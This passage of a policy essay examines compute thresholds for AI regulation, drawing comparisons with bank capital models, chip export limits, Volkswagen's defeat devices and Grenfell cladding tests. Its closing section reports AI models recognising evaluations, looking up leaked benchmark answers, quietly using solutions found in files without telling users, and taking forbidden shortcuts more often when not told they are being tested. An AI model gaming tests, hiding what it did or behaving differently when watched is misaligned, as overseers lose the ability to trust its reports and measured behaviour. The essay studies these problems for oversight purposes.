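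The corrected values are 1.82 for E, 482 for A, 2,085 for B, 0.348 for α and 0.366 for β. For a run with Gopher's compute, the published coefficients imply an optimum of about 32 billion weights and 3 trillion tokens, while the corrected ones imply about 72 billion weights and 1.3 trillion tokens, which is very close to Chinchilla.

The correction also raises the predicted loss for the hypothetical AI model with 200 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens, from 1.84 to 1.91. That difference of 0.07 is larger than the effect of ten times more compute, which the published formula predicts would lower the loss by about 0.04. A limit based on predicted loss could therefore have been wrong by more than the tenfold gap between the European and Californian compute thresholds. The error went uncorrected for two years, and outsiders found it only because the graph was detailed enough for them to recover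 the data.

### What better algorithms do to a fixed threshold

The geology of Kazakhstan stayed the same while seismologists argued about it. The relation between compute and capability changes every year, because developers find ways to get the same ability from less computation. Effective compute allows for this by adjusting training compute for improvements in algorithms and expressing the result in the FLOP of a reference year. If algorithms become g times more efficient each year, then after t years

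effective compute = C × gᵗ

The compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls by the same factor. The table starts from an ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU threshold. Its last column shows how soon better algorithms would use up a tenfold safety margin like the one Heim and Koessler suggest.

| Yearly improvement | Compute for the same ability after three years | Effective compute of a 10²⁵ FLOP model after three years | Time to use up a tenfold margin |
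|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.3 years |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.1 years |
| 5 times | 8 × 10²² FLOP | 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.4 years |

Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a 10²⁵ FLOP training run cost $7 million in 2024. Three years later, the computing for a model with the same ability would cost about $875,000 at the slowest of these rates and $56,000 at the fastest, even if chips became no cheaper. Many more people could then afford to train such a model, and their training runs would all fall below the threshold.

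Estimates of g vary about as widely as the values in the table. Research cited in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* found that better algorithms were worth a doubling of compute every nine months, or about 2.5 times a year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of 2.8 times a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. Across that interval, the compute needed to match a 10²⁵ FLOP model three years later could be anywhere from 7 × 10²² to 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a 25-fold range.

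There may not even be a single rate of algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tries to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. The combined effects of individual inventions, measured mostly on small AI models, explain less than a hundredfold gain, or about 1.5 times a year. Most of the rest came from replacing an older type of network with the transformer, whose advantage grows with the amount of compute. Efficiency would therefore improve faster at the frontier than for small developers, so a rate measured in one setting would be wrong for the other.

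The rate may also have changed recently. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that loss in OpenAI's models fell about seven times faster from February 2026 than before. Some of this may reflect larger training runs, so it does not give a new value for g, but it is a reason not to rely on estimates from 2024. Outsiders cannot easily make better estimates without compute figures, and Costa found none published for any closed system released in 2026.

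A regulator can avoid estimating g by using compute only to rank AI models. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025) recommends setting the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, not to track a fixed level of ability. This fits the EU's legal test, which compares a model with the frontier, but it works less well for an absolute danger, such as the ability to help a novice make a known pathogen. If the best model of 2026 could do that, the 50th-best model of 2029 probably could too, and by then it would fall outside the rule.

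### What the compute threshold leaves out

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, argued in a 2025 article with writers from Google DeepMind that developers now improve AI models not only through better pretraining but also in ways that the original relation between compute and capability did not include. If so, updating the threshold would not be enough. When legislators drafted the EU AI Act, pretraining took 90 to 99% of training compute, so total training compute nearly equalled pretraining compute, and the link between compute and capability was fairly reliable.

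Reasoning training weakened the link between pretraining compute and capability. It uses reinforcement learning to teach an AI model to work through a problem in steps before answering. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which was probably the same model with reasoning training and more time to work on each answer. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50% to 95% on hard competition maths. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and that using the same compute for more pretraining would have changed the scores very little.

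The law counts the compute used for reasoning training but gives it no extra weight. Suppose a developer pretrains an AI model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, then uses a tenth as much for reasoning training. The total is 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the EU threshold, although the model may have improved as much as o1 did. Multiplying reasoning compute by a fixed number would not solve the problem for long, because the benefit of reasoning training depends on how good the pretrained model is and probably shrinks as developers do more reasoning training.

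According to Epoch AI, the compute used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months in 2025, while pretraining compute was growing fourfold to fivefold a year. At those rates, reasoning training that started at a tenth of pretraining compute would match it within four to seven months. The supply of chips would soon limit such growth. But a formula fitted when reasoning training was a small addition would not describe AI models for which it makes up half the training compute.

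Training totals also omit the compute that a model uses when it answers. A model with 200 billion weights performs about 4 × 10¹¹ operations for each token it writes, so a reply of 1,000 tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations and a million tokens of reasoning take at least 4 × 10¹⁷. With the longer reasoning, the model may solve problems that it could not solve in the short reply, but its training compute is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in both cases. A wealthy user can therefore get better results from a model than the regulator assumed when setting the threshold.

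Tools and supporting software have a similar effect. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, which makes Anthropic's models much better at programming by connecting them to other software. In 2023 researchers estimated that individual improvements made after training, such as better prompts and tools, each had the same effect as multiplying training compute by 5 to 30. A tenfold margin would cover some of these improvements but not others, and it also has to cover better pretraining. If pretraining became three times more efficient each year for two years and developers then added one such improvement, the combined effect would be the same as multiplying training compute by 45 to 270.

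These equivalents are rough, since each comes from particular tasks and old AI models. But more recent evidence supports the same conclusion. Sam McCandlish disclosed that some Claude models advanced the frontier in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is hard to explain if raw training compute still determines capability as it did in 2023. Epoch AI nevertheless thinks that the most advanced abilities will probably continue to appear first in the models that use the most compute. If so, a regulator can still use a threshold to decide which models to examine, even if the threshold is a poor guide to what a particular model can do.

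### Which errors backtesting can find

Backtesting is good at finding a wrong constant because the errors all go in the same direction. If a company's AI models repeatedly score higher than a formula predicts, and by a similar amount, the regulator can adjust the constant for that company, as seismologists did for Soviet explosions in Kazakhstan. But the test needs data from the company or test site in question. A formula that fits published AI models can be wrong for a company that publishes nothing, just as one that fits every Nevada explosion can be wrong for Soviet ones.

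A safety margin larger than the error can compensate for a wrong constant, but it makes the opposite mistake more likely. The United States could have ignored any Soviet test with an estimated yield below 600 kilotons, which would have prevented nearly all of the false accusations. But if the geology had been like Nevada's, the Soviet Union could have tested bombs of up to four times the legal yield without being accused. Lowering a compute threshold involves a similar tradeoff, since it covers more harmless AI models.

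Backtesting can make a theory with a missing variable look better than it is. In 2023 a regulator could have checked the relation between compute and capability against years of AI models and found that it held reasonably well, because none of them had much reasoning training. The error would have appeared only with the first models that did. A regulator who then raised the constant in the relation to fit those models would have overestimated the capability of every model without reasoning training. Adding a safety margin helps only if somebody can estimate how much capability the missing variable could add, and nobody could have estimated that for reasoning training before o1.

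The remaining kind of error is to use a theory outside its range of validity. In 1958, experts in Geneva designed a worldwide network of seismic stations to police a complete ban on nuclear tests. According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), the experts had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, of 1.7 kilotons. Further American tests that October suggested that 10 to 15 times as many earthquakes as expected would resemble an explosion of a given size. The American delegation presented the new data in January 1959, less than five months after the experts had agreed on the network. Doubts about seismic monitoring later helped prevent a complete ban.

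A regulator can often spot this kind of error before anything goes wrong by comparing a forecast's inputs with the data behind it, as the range checks in Appendix K do for reactors. The experts in Geneva, for example, knew that they had data from only one explosion. An AI regulator can also use backtests like those on the Pythia models to see how quickly errors grow as forecasts move further from the data, and widen the margin accordingly. Beyond the largest model anyone has trained, there are no results to check, so the regulator has to judge how wide the margin should be.

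## How do firms game thresholds that rest on calculation?

Most of the gaming that researchers have documented is legal. A firm that supplies the inputs to a calculation can choose favourable estimates, as German banks appear to have done with the risk of their loans. A firm that knows the formula can design a product to score just below the threshold, as the chip maker Nvidia openly did with products for China. There appears to be no public case of an AI developer doing either to escape a compute threshold, although the rules leave several ways to try.

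### How a bank's own estimate sets its capital

A bank's capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Banks usually find capital more expensive than borrowed money, so they have a reason to hold no more than the rules require. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets international minimum standards, which national authorities turn into law.

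The first standard, from 1988, required a bank to hold capital equal to 8% of any ordinary company loan. A €10 million loan required €800,000 whether the borrower was solid or nearly bankrupt. This rule favoured risky loans because they paid more interest. The second standard, Basel II, which reached Germany in 2007, let large banks use their own predictive models, known as internal models, to estimate each borrower's probability of default (PD), the chance that it will fail to pay within a year.

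The Basel Committee's *IRB approach* sets out how such an estimate determines the capital for a loan. In the simpler version for company loans under Basel II, the formula amounts to

K = 1.06 × LGD × (S − PD) × m

K is the capital as a share of the loan. LGD is the share the bank loses if the borrower defaults. Regulators fixed it at 45% for ordinary unsecured loans. S is the default rate to expect in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse, and m adjusts for the length of the loan. The regulators' formula calculates both S and m from the bank's estimate of PD, so the whole result depends on that estimate.

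For a PD of 0.38%, S is about 8.3% and m is about 1.37. The required capital is then 1.06 × 0.45 × (0.083 − 0.0038) × 1.37, or about 5.2% of the loan. On a €10 million loan, the bank needs about €519,000. If the true PD were 0.54%, it should hold about €609,000, so the low estimate lowers its requirement by about €90,000.

### What German banks did with the estimates

Supervisors had to approve a bank's internal models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans under the new rules and others under the old ones. It estimated default probabilities for both, but only the estimates for loans under the new rules affected its capital requirement.

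Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used this gradual introduction to compare different banks' estimates for the same borrower. Their central-bank records covered loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012, including loans made by the 45 German banks that adopted the new approach. Some companies had loans from two of these banks, one already under the new rules and the other not yet under them. Both banks estimated the same quantity, but the estimates used to calculate capital requirements were 22 to 29% lower than those not yet used for that purpose.

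*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2016), an earlier version of the study, also found that banks' regulatory estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates. The later version found no such shortfall for loans still under the old rules, where a low estimate did not benefit the bank.

Banks with more to gain underreported more. Banks with less capital to spare gave lower estimates for the same company in the same year, as did banks that depended more on lending for their income. The error was also proportionately largest for the safest borrowers, where a small cut in the estimate saves the most capital. The table shows this for loans under the new rules.

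| Bank's estimate of default probability | Actual default rate divided by the estimate | Capital per €100 of unsecured loan, using the estimate | Capital using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Almost 10 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Behn and colleagues calculate that if the formula had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for these loans, 76% more than they had to hold.

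This does not prove that anyone falsified a number. Estimates for existing loans did not fall when a portfolio moved to the new rules. The problem was mostly in new lending. In 2009, defaults exceeded the estimates by about 0.8 percentage points more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. One innocent explanation is that a bank tends to win the customers its own model rates too favourably. But the banks charged higher interest on loans under the new rules, even to the same company, which suggests they knew about the extra risk. The interest-rate data cover only a small part of the sample, so this evidence is weaker than the comparison of estimates.

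Supervisors had approved all of these predictive models in advance, but their approval gave less protection than it seemed to. They examined the models one at a time, with too few loans in each to make a bias obvious, and they did not see the interest rates.

### Floors under the estimates

Regulators have responded by limiting how far a bank's own estimates can lower its capital requirement. One limit is a floor on an input, the probability of default (PD), which the Basel Committee does not allow below 0.05% except for loans to governments. This floor would have done little in Germany, where the average estimate for the safest group of loans was already above it at 0.06%, while 0.53% of those borrowers defaulted.

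A second floor applies to the bank's risk-weighted assets, the total of its loans and other positions adjusted for risk. The bank calculates this total with its internal models and again with the regulators' standard method, and the Basel Committee requires it to use at least 72.5% of the standard figure. If the standard method gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. With a capital requirement of 8%, it must then hold €5.8 billion in capital instead of €4.8 billion.

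The floor limits how much a bank can gain from low estimates, but a bank can still underestimate risk if its total stays above the floor. A bank whose honest figure was €90 billion could report €75 billion without reaching the floor. The German averages suggest that this leeway matters. Loans under the new rules had an average risk weight of 49.0%, about 80% of the 61.6% average for loans under the old rules. The comparison is rough because the two groups contained different loans, but a floor of 72.5% on the total would not have corrected a gap of that size.

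It is too early to say how much the floor helps in practice. The Basel Committee's *Transitional arrangements* raise it in steps from 50% in 2023 to 72.5% in 2028, but countries have set their own dates.

### Backtesting for trading risk

Regulators can check a bank's forecasts of trading losses much faster. Each day the bank forecasts a loss that its actual loss should exceed on only 1% of days, or about 2.5 days in a 250-day trading year. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* multiplies the bank's risk figure by a factor that rises with the number of days on which losses exceeded the forecast.

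| Days in 250 on which losses exceeded the forecast | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 1.70 |
| 6 | 1.76 |
| 7 | 1.83 |
| 8 | 1.88 |
| 9 | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | 2.00 |

A bank whose correct loss forecast is €100 million might instead report €88.3 million, a figure its losses will exceed on 2% of days if its results follow a bell curve. For simplicity, this example treats the forecast itself as the risk figure. If losses exceed the reported figure on four or fewer days, the bank holds 1.50 × 88.3, or €132 million, instead of €150 million. With five such days, it holds 1.70 × 88.3, or €150 million, so the penalty cancels the saving.

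The number of bad days a bank records also depends on chance. According to the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, a bank whose losses exceed its forecast on 2% of days still has a 43.9% chance of four or fewer bad days in a year, while a bank with a correct forecast has a 10.8% chance of five or more. Weighting each multiplier by its probability, the first bank would hold about €147 million in capital on average and the second about €153 million. Understating risk slightly would therefore still reduce the capital a bank holds on average, if the supervisor took no other action. Larger understatements are riskier, because a bank whose losses exceeded its forecast on 5% of days would almost certainly have five or more bad days, and the supervisor can stop a bank from using its internal model altogether.

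The count also ignores the size of each loss, so it gives little protection against positions that rarely lose money but lose a great deal when they do. Another Basel test can catch some omissions by comparing the daily profits calculated from the internal model's risk factors with those from the bank's full valuation of its positions. If the two differ too much, the trading desk has to use the standard method.

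Evidence that backtesting changes behaviour is mixed at best. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, whose 2017 study Behn and colleagues cite, found that banks' trading losses exceeded their forecasts more often after their capital fell, which suggests that banks understated risk when capital was scarce. Backtesting revealed the pattern but evidently did not prevent it. Some evidence suggests that an outside benchmark helps. In the German data, banks underreported risk less for the few borrowers rated by an independent agency, whose ratings a supervisor could compare with the bank's estimates.

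Loans are much harder to backtest than trades. If a bank lends to 200 companies and 0.53% of such companies default each year, it should expect about one default a year. It would see none in roughly a third of years, and a year without defaults would also fit an estimate of 0.06%.

In March 2026, American regulators proposed ending the use of internal models for loans. Banks with at least $700 billion in assets would instead use standard methods for credit risk, according to Orrick (2026). Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) explains that banks could still use internal models for trading risk, but only with approval and only for desks where the models were robust enough. The 72.5% floor would not apply to those models, according to Forvis Mazars' *Basel III*. On 1 December 2026, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, told Congress that she expected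 a final vote that month, according to Schroeder (2026).

### Chips designed to fall below an export limit

Unlike a bank that misstates its risk by shading its estimates, a chip maker can report every number accurately and still defeat the purpose of a threshold. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. It multiplied a chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip needed a licence if the product was at least 4,800 and the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

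Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 4,992, and exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Within about a month Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same score but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. It later sold the H800, a similarly altered version of the H100. The H800's score of about 15,800 was more than three times the limit, but the chip was legal to export because it met only one of the two conditions for restriction. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

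The department closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the data-rate condition. It also added performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, so that firms could not replace one large chip with several small ones. A lower tier covered chips that scored at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia then designed the H20. Its score is 148 × 16, or 2,368, which is 1.3% below 2,400, and its density is about 2.9. But it reads its memory at 4 terabytes per second, faster than the original H100's 3.35. The formula left out memory speed, so Nvidia could increase it without raising the score. Memory speed often limits how fast an AI model writes text, so the H20 was much more useful for running AI models than one would expect from its score.

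In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched the H20's memory or data-transfer speed. A few months later the government agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering licences case by case for chips with a score below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6.5 terabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, which scores about 15,800, is within these limits. The policy also requires independent testing in the United States to confirm a chip's specifications, which adds a measurement to a rule that had relied on calculation.

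The 2023 revision ended sales of the A800 and H800, but the revision took a year, and Nvidia had a new design within months.

### Possible ways around a compute threshold

Training compute resembles chip performance more than loan risk, because a developer can choose how much to use. A developer that moves just below a compute threshold avoids all the duties that the threshold triggers, whereas a bank that slightly lowers its risk estimate only slightly reduces the capital it must hold.

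A developer gives up little by doing so. A developer that had planned a training run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP could cut it to 9.9 × 10²⁴ and fall below the EU threshold. Under the published Chinchilla formula, the hypothetical AI model from the first section would then have a loss only about 0.002 higher. If many developers did this, AI models would cluster just under the threshold. Researchers could look for such a cluster, as economists do around tax thresholds, but only if developers published their compute figures.

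A firm whose models fall below a compute threshold is not necessarily evading it. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below 10²⁶ FLOP, but the company has argued for a lower threshold, which it would be unlikely to do if it had sized its training runs to avoid the law.

Distillation is common because small AI models are cheaper to run, but its use to escape regulation remains hypothetical. In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, Harned describes how a company could train a large "teacher" model that it never markets in the EU, then use it to train a smaller "student" for European customers.

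Suppose the teacher has 2 trillion weights and took 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The student has 70 billion weights and trains on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the teacher generates 500 billion of those tokens, that adds 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, at two operations per weight per token. The student's total is 8.3 × 10²⁴, below the EU threshold, because the teacher's training does not count. If the teacher generated a trillion tokens, the total would be 1.03 × 10²⁵ and the student would be covered. Harned notes that the strategy might fail anyway, since the EU can also classify a model by its capabilities.

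Developers could also split the work between companies or between AI models. Two companies might train the same model in turn and each declare only its own share of the compute. The European Commission's principle of counting all contributing compute would defeat this if the Commission knew about both stages. Splitting work between separate models is harder to address. Harned describes an experiment in which researchers passed answers between six openly available language models, and the combination outperformed GPT-4o on an automated test of response quality. The experiment provides little evidence about dangerous abilities. But if six such models had each used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, their total would be 5.4 × 10²⁵ and none would cross the EU threshold alone, so a threshold for single models does not obviously cover the combination.

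Other methods depend on what counts as training. A developer might describe part of a run as a failed experiment, or publish its synthetic data and argue that the compute used to generate it no longer counts. Erben and colleagues recommend counting everything that directly contributes to the released model's weights unless a specific exclusion applies, in which case the developer must show that it does. They also note that frequent updates make it hard to tell a new model from a modified old one.

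The closest parallel to a bank's internal model is the forecast that a developer may submit to rebut the EU's presumption. A developer could fit several scaling curves and submit the one that predicts the lowest scores. Each curve might be defensible, just as each German bank's predictive model had won approval. The Commission could detect bias by comparing a company's forecasts with later results, but a company that trains one or two large AI models a year would take years to produce ten comparisons.

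### How regulators could verify declared compute

Regulators can catch a false figure by verifying it, but when a developer has deliberately kept the true figure low, they need other powers, such as the EU's power to designate models.

Erben and colleagues discuss checking whether the two official counting methods agree. Suppose a developer declares 150 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens, which gives 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its records show that 20,000 H100 chips ran for 20 days, enough for 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP at peak speed. The two figures match only if the chips averaged 26% of their peak. At 40%, a plausible rate, the total would be 1.4 × 10²⁵, which gives the regulator reason to ask questions. The gap might be innocent, caused by crashes or by experiments that do not count. A developer that supplies both sets of records can also make them agree.

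Records from a cloud provider are harder to falsify because the provider bills for chips and hours. But they do not show how efficiently the chips ran, or whether the chips were training a model or serving customers. If a developer owns its data centres, there is no outside provider to supply such records.

Inspectors could also repeat part of the training. The developer would save copies of the weights at regular intervals, and an inspector would pick one interval at random, rerun it and check that it produced the next saved copy. This ties the declared calculation to the AI model. But it requires access to secret weights and data, and an honest repeat may not match exactly because of small differences in how chips round numbers. It also would not reveal a training run that the developer never declared.

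Erben and colleagues consider protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large clusters of chips as ways to find undeclared runs. Employees may know the purpose of a run that looks ordinary from outside, unless the company has divided the work so finely that few of them see the total.

Monitoring clusters requires its own threshold, which firms can also avoid. President Biden's executive order covered data centres with a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations per second and fast internal networks. At full speed, such a centre would take less than 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Ten centres with half that capacity could do the same work in under two and a half days without any of them reaching the limit. Harned cites research on training across distant sites with slower connections, which could eventually make splitting the work this way practical for the largest AI models.

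## How do firms and AI models distort test results?

Firms have distorted safety tests by building products that behave better in the laboratory than in use, and by hiding unfavourable results. There appears to be no public case of an AI developer doing either to stay below a danger threshold, but at least one has presented commercial benchmark results selectively. AI models can also distort results. Many can distinguish tests from real use, although nobody designed them to, and some behave differently when they detect a test.

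### Diesel cars that detected the laboratory test

Carmakers must certify to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that their vehicles meet federal emission standards, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The main test takes place on rollers in a laboratory, where the car follows a published sequence of speeds. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche equipped some diesel cars with software that detected when the car was being tested and turned the emission controls fully on only then. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, at up to 40 times the legal standard.

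Researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, exposed the gap in 2014 by measuring diesel cars' emissions on the road with portable instruments. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the standard. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* credits this work with leading regulators to the software. Volkswagen at first blamed technical faults and recalled cars for an update, but California's regulator tested them again and found little improvement. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after the agencies refused to approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation.

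The researchers measured the quantity that the law limits, under conditions that the software did not detect as a test. They did not need to know anything about the software to do this.

Soon after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told manufacturers that it would add checks for such software to its own testing, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. The EPA did not say what the checks would be, so manufacturers could not program cars to pass them.

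Since September 2017 the European Union has required new types of car to pass a road test as well as the laboratory test. A diesel car may emit 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre in the laboratory. The road limit was at first 168 milligrams, and regulators later cut it to 114 and then 88. The road limit is higher partly to allow for errors in the portable instruments used on the road. Traffic and weather also make a road test harder to repeat, which is a reason to keep the laboratory test.

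### Cladding tests and desktop studies

In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. The fire spread through panels that builders had fitted over foam insulation. The panels had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry (2024), the British government had seen panels of this type burn violently in a large test in 2001, but it kept the results confidential and did not tighten its rules.

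Government guidance allowed combustible insulation on a tall building if a large mock-up of the wall passed a fire test. A pass applied only to the exact combination of panel, insulation and fixings in the mock-up. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that Celotex, which made most of the tower's insulation, passed the test in 2014 with fire-resisting boards at critical points in the wall. The test report did not mention the boards, and Celotex marketed the insulation as acceptable for buildings over 18 metres tall.

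Kingspan, which made some of the insulation on Grenfell Tower, used a single test from 2005 to sell its product for tall buildings in general. It kept doing so after a later version of the product did disastrously in tests in 2007 and 2008. Arconic, which made the tower's panels, concealed how dangerous they were when folded into box shapes, the form the builders used there.

Building inspectors also accepted desktop studies, in which an engineer used tests of similar walls to argue that an untested wall would pass. In 2014 the Building Control Alliance, an industry body, listed them as an acceptable option. A desktop study is a kind of model-based certification, like the analysis that the FAA accepts for a slightly modified aircraft. But an aircraft manufacturer must show that its method has proved reliable, whereas cladding engineers had no comparable method for predicting how fire would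 spread through a new combination of materials.

A desktop study based on Celotex's test would have overstated the protection of other walls, because undisclosed boards had protected the tested one. The tested wall also had cement-based outer panels, while Grenfell's panels had polyethylene cores, and nobody tested the tower's combination of materials before the fire. AI forecasts could fail in the same way, because a curve fitted to badly elicited test scores reproduces their errors.

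In 2018 the government banned combustible materials in the outer walls of new blocks of flats in England over 18 metres tall, so builders could no longer use a mock-up test or a desktop study to justify them.

### What AI developers gain from a distorted score

An AI developer can gain from test scores that are too high or too low. High scores attract customers, while a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities can spare the company expensive safeguards or a delayed release. A regulator could therefore require developers to put at least as much computing power, staff time and supporting software into dangerous-capability evaluations as into the benchmarks they advertise.

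Meta's launch of Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 is a well-documented case of selective testing. The model reached second place on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two replies from anonymous AI models. Meta had entered a version tuned for conversation, and the version it released to the public ranked about 32nd. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the site before the launch.

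Choosing the best of many results inflates a score even if every test is fair. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. A company that reported the lowest score on a weapons test would understate the danger by the same amount. To prevent this, a regulator could make developers register evaluations in advance and report every result, as many countries require for clinical trials.

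Training on test questions is hard to prove because developers keep most of their training data secret. In January 2025 Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and Epoch AI was withholding some problems as a check. No evidence emerged that OpenAI broke the agreement, but readers of its earlier FrontierMath score had not known about the access.

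AI models can also look up a test's answers while taking it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that answers to BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, had leaked onto public web pages. In some cases Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the benchmark and obtained its protected answers. Anthropic later improved its detection of such cases and lowered two published scores, from 83.97% to 83.73% and from 86.81% to 86.57%. Each correction was about three questions out of more than 1,200. Any undetected cases would still inflate the scores.

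A model may not disclose that it found the answer. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.1 programming tasks whose solutions were in the files, and 70.1% of the time the model used them without telling the user.

Leaked answers make an AI model look more capable than it is, so in a dangerous-capability evaluation they make the regulator too cautious. Training a model on a behaviour test's questions is more dangerous, because a model that has learned to refuse a standard set of harmful requests will pass the test but may still help with an unfamiliar one.

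Deliberately weak elicitation would be hard to prove, because honest testers in a hurry can get the same low score. A developer's testing choices can change a score substantially, as they did with OpenAI's o3. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of the FrontierMath problems, but in April 2025 Epoch AI measured about 10% for the released version. OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power, so both figures could be accurate.

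A developer also gains from stopping early if it only has to report whether the AI model ever succeeded. A model with a true success rate of 1% has a 90% chance of failing ten times in a row, but almost no chance of failing a thousand times in a row. A regulator can remove this incentive by basing its decision on the upper bound for the success rate, which is about 3/n after n attempts with no success. A developer that makes fewer attempts then gets a higher bound.

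Setting the decisive score in advance would also make it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's threshold decisions about new models as ultimately "a function of vibes", but thinks most of the decisions are good.

### AI models that recognise tests

Volkswagen's engineers wrote its software to detect tests. AI models seem to acquire a similar ability as they become more capable. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) worked with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, to measure this ability in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to identify which came from tests.

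The researchers scored each model by the probability that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition would score 1. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model tested from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored higher than its predecessors. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest and has since had several successors.

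Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound on what AI models notice when nobody asks, assuming the models answer honestly. The records of real use also came from public sources and may not resemble a company's own traffic.

Some models say, without being asked, that they may be in a test. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, did so significantly more often than earlier models. That month, Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese AI models had gone from almost never recognising tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that counting written remarks gives only a lower bound on how often models recognise tests, because a model may recognise one without mentioning it.

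Anthropic's latest figures, which also draw on the AI model's internal activity, come from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). In 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, an AI judge found signs that the model had treated a simulated situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how much the behaviour changed, or whether it became better or worse.

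Other research suggests that recognising a test often has little effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues that found a compliance gap above 1% in only 5 of 25 AI models. It also cites evidence that models respond more to safety tests than to capability tests.

Recognizing a test can make a model look worse as well as better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared AI agents' responses to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in comparable real use. All six models in the OpenAI study did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference, but describing the test's purpose changed its performance substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects.

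A small experiment with a newer model gave a different result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took forbidden shortcuts in 34% of runs of one task, but in only 7% when the instructions described the task as part of a benchmark. The figures for Fable 5.1 were 57% and 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days and peralice calls the result very tentative, but it suggests that findings about one generation of AI models may not hold for the next.

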